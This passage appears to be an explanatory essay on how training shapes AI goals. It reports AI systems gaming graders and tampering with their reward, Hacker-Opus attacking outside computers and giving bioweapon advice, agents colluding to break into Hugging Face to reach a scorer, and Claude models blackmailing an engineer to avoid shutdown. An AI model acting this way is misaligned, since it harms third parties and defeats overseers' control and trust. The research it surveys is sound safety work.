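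Models don't always reveal such reasoning, so the researchers measured it by changing what models believed. They took two copies of the same model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy's documents implied that graders reward a compact way of writing loops in Python, the list comprehension, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary for-loops. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies programming tasks and calculated

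grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader likes them) − (rate when the grader dislikes them).

If the first copy used comprehensions 75 per cent of the time and the second 25 per cent, the gap would be 50 points. A model that ignored both parties would score about zero, and one that sided with the leadership would score below zero. The two parties must have opposite preferences. If the model had a belief about only one of them, it might write comprehensions simply because it inferred that the user would like them too.

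The researchers applied this test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The gap in favor of the grader tended to grow as training went on. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed small.

The same pattern appeared in a test of honesty, in which a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed for its task. The late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task, while the early version's depended on this only slightly.

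To check that the method measures what it should, the researchers tried it on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to exploit faulty scoring. Its gap averaged 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The researchers also trained three copies to be sycophantic, one toward users, one toward graders and one toward OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each copy favored the party it had been trained to please. All three had the same training method, so the differences in whom they favored came from the data.

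Anthropic reports related evidence in its system cards, which describe each model's abilities and risks. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. In the card for Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the model increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its environment for reward.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model is left to exploit rewards unchecked. They trained a large Claude model on 80 environments where they knew cheating would be rewarded. The model, which they call Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat in these environments and then did much worse things elsewhere. In simulations, it attacked outside companies' computers to get an answer key, tampered with its own reward, and gave advice on biological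 weapons to satisfy a grader. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorized attack.

But where there was no clear grader and no misconduct that would earn a high reward, Hacker-Opus appeared aligned. The researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the task at hand. They found it very hard to tell from ordinary alignment tests that anything was wrong.

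These results support the pessimists' general expectation that training for good work can produce a system with a different goal. But human evolution suggests a different form of failure. The models came to pursue something close to the criterion that trained them, while people mostly don't think about their genetic fitness and pursue food, sex and company instead. A human equivalent of Hacker-Opus would look for ways to spread their genes at every opportunity, and would break the law to do so.

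Some optimists had also expected the human pattern, arguing that reinforcement learning would produce habits suited to the training tasks rather than a general pursuit of reward. Hacker-Opus is a counterexample, at least when many of the training environments reward cheating.

The evidence points mostly to rewards as the cause. The environments that produced Hacker-Opus rewarded cheating, and selection would have favored cheating there too. But comparing the model only with an earlier version of itself doesn't show how much of the change came from the faulty rewards and how much from additional training. Training a second model for equally long in environments that didn't reward cheating would help separate the two.

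### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

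Many of the agents had unknowingly received impossible tasks. They had found a way to produce correct answers without doing the work, but believed that the scorer would check how they got the answers. OpenAI seems not to have built such a check. METR analyzed the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and each agent could have several motives.

| Apparent motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
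|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or other agents' records | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An AI system labeled these motives, and METR did not have time to check the labels closely. Even so, the near-unanimous interest in the scorer resembles what Højmark and colleagues measured. Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them.

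The agents' cooperation with one another was more unexpected. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information that would help the others, and METR did not notice any of them free-riding. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, lists this cooperation among the things she had been very wrong about.

Biology can explain the altruism after the fact. Most of the agents ran on the same model, and selection favors sacrifices among identical relatives whenever the others gain more than the one making the sacrifice loses. But if the agents had freeloaded, biology could have explained that too, as competition between individuals. 1a3orn saw the same weakness in Kwa's list. Training may be a simpler explanation, since an OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some cases.

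Qi, Wright and colleagues placed Hacker-Opus in a simulation based on this incident, and it took part in the attack. They tentatively conclude that rewarded cheating is a plausible contributor to such attacks. In a separate assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. It found that biased reasoning was less common in its newer models and suggests that better training environments were responsible. Its tests before release had not detected misalignment this severe.

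### Narrow training that changes a model's character

A small amount of training on one subject sometimes changes a model's behaviour on almost everything, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers trained Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. Its rate of misaligned answers to general questions rose from zero to 40.7 per cent.

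The training data fit both "give reckless advice about money" and "be harmful in general", much as the color and the door coincided in Hubinger and colleagues' mazes. But the human case suggests the narrower result, reckless advice about money, because selection gave people many separate drives. A taste for sweetness, for example, doesn't make people cruel. A closer biological parallel is the pug, whose breathing trouble came along with its flat face. But knowing that traits can be linked isn't enough to predict that bad financial advice would come with general malice.

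It is unclear how common the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers have found it across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, including methods that change the weights only in a very restricted way. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, and mainly in those with more than 200 billion parameters, far more than Llama-3.3-70B has. Different training data may explain some of the disagreement, and different scoring may too, because the measured rate can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

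The optimizer's settings affect how misaligned a model becomes. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned. Stopping training early prevented misalignment in most cases and kept over 90 per cent of task performance. In models that outsiders can train only through a company's interface, a lower learning rate removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of task performance.

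In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different schedules for the learning rate and other settings, hoping that training would settle on a less harmful solution. They found no strong runs that were better aligned overall while fitting the training data equally well. This is compatible with the previous result, despite the apparent conflict, if misalignment depends on how far training goes rather than the route it takes. A lower learning rate or an early stop leaves the model closer to where it began.

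Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterwards. So the result depended partly on what the model had learned from its earlier training. The equivalence proofs don't cover this, because they describe the next step from a system's current state. The experiments with ES-trained models didn't test for it either, so nobody can yet say whether mutation would produce the same change of character.

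### Training that instilled what developers wanted

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually detailed account from Anthropic of training that succeeded. The company's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered three explanations: training might have accidentally rewarded such behavior, the behavior might have spread from other training, or safety training might have left a gap that the model filled with what it had learned from human writing.

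They concluded that the third was largely responsible. Most of the safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, which did not prepare the model to act on its own. In these tests, the model seemed to treat the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and to behave as AIs do in such stories. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If this is correct, the blackmail came from imitation and was not a correlate of anything Anthropic had rewarded. The story of the sweet tooth includes nothing comparable to imitation.

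The researchers then tried several ways to correct the behavior in Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Size (tokens) | Misbehavior (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15 |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3 |
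| More examples with reasons | 85 million | 1 |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1 |

The second row is what a pessimist would expect. The model trained on roughly 10,000 examples of the right behavior in situations much like the test, and barely improved. The last row is much more encouraging for optimists. In that data the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, yet the model behaved far better when it had to act for itself. Most of the improvement came from a data preparation step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes the character the company wants its models to have. Without that step, the rate was 19 per cent.

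Training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on examples close to the test brought its rate of blackmail near zero, but the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from those examples. Anthropic had meant to instill good character, but the training partly taught the model to do well on the test.

All of these models learned by gradient methods, yet their results ranged from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues used direct imitation for most of the experiments, but say that reinforcement learning on the same prompts, with suitable rewards, had similar effects. So the content of the data mattered a lot. We couldn't have learned from evolution which content would work, because animals don't genetically inherit explanations of why their ancestors behaved as they did.

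In a smaller model, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution also survived later reinforcement learning. But that later training was itself meant to make the model harmless, so it was a much easier test than the 80 environments that rewarded Hacker-Opus for cheating. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat in such environments. They also warn that Claude Opus 4.5's perfect score on these tests doesn't guarantee good behavior elsewhere.

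### Knowing the objective and having it

Yudkowsky pointed out that the human genome contains no representation of inclusive genetic fitness. People needed thousands of years of culture to form the concept, so selection could not attach a desire to it.

Good language models, by contrast, can define inclusive genetic fitness and describe in detail what their developers want from them. Developers can also write down their intentions and train the model on the text. Optimists conclude that gradient descent can connect a model's motives to concepts the model already has, whereas natural selection had to work through tastes and urges.

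The standard reply is that understanding a goal is different from having it. Humans are good evidence for this, because biologists have understood genetic fitness for decades and rarely try to maximize their own. But people formed the concept long after selection had shaped their drives. A language model usually learns what "honest" and "helpful" mean before developers start rewarding it for being either, so that training can use the concepts from the beginning.

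Experiments support both sides. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to behave better, which suggests they had done more than memorize it. But the models gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", so they had learned a description of a character without fully adopting it as their own.

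The model that learned to give risky financial advice shows the same gap in reverse. Its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. The researchers then strengthened a pattern of internal activity they had linked to honesty in the original model. The score rose to as much as 79.4 per cent, and they inferred that the training had left the model's representation of honesty intact, though the model used it less.

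A rich understanding of the world also makes new kinds of failure possible. Unlike a squirrel, which cannot form a theory of what selection rewards and act on it, a language model can learn that it has a grader, work out what the grader checks, and notice where this differs from what its developers want. In the o3 run that Højmark and colleagues studied, the model's behavior came to depend more on its beliefs about the grader, but not more on its beliefs about what OpenAI's leadership wanted.
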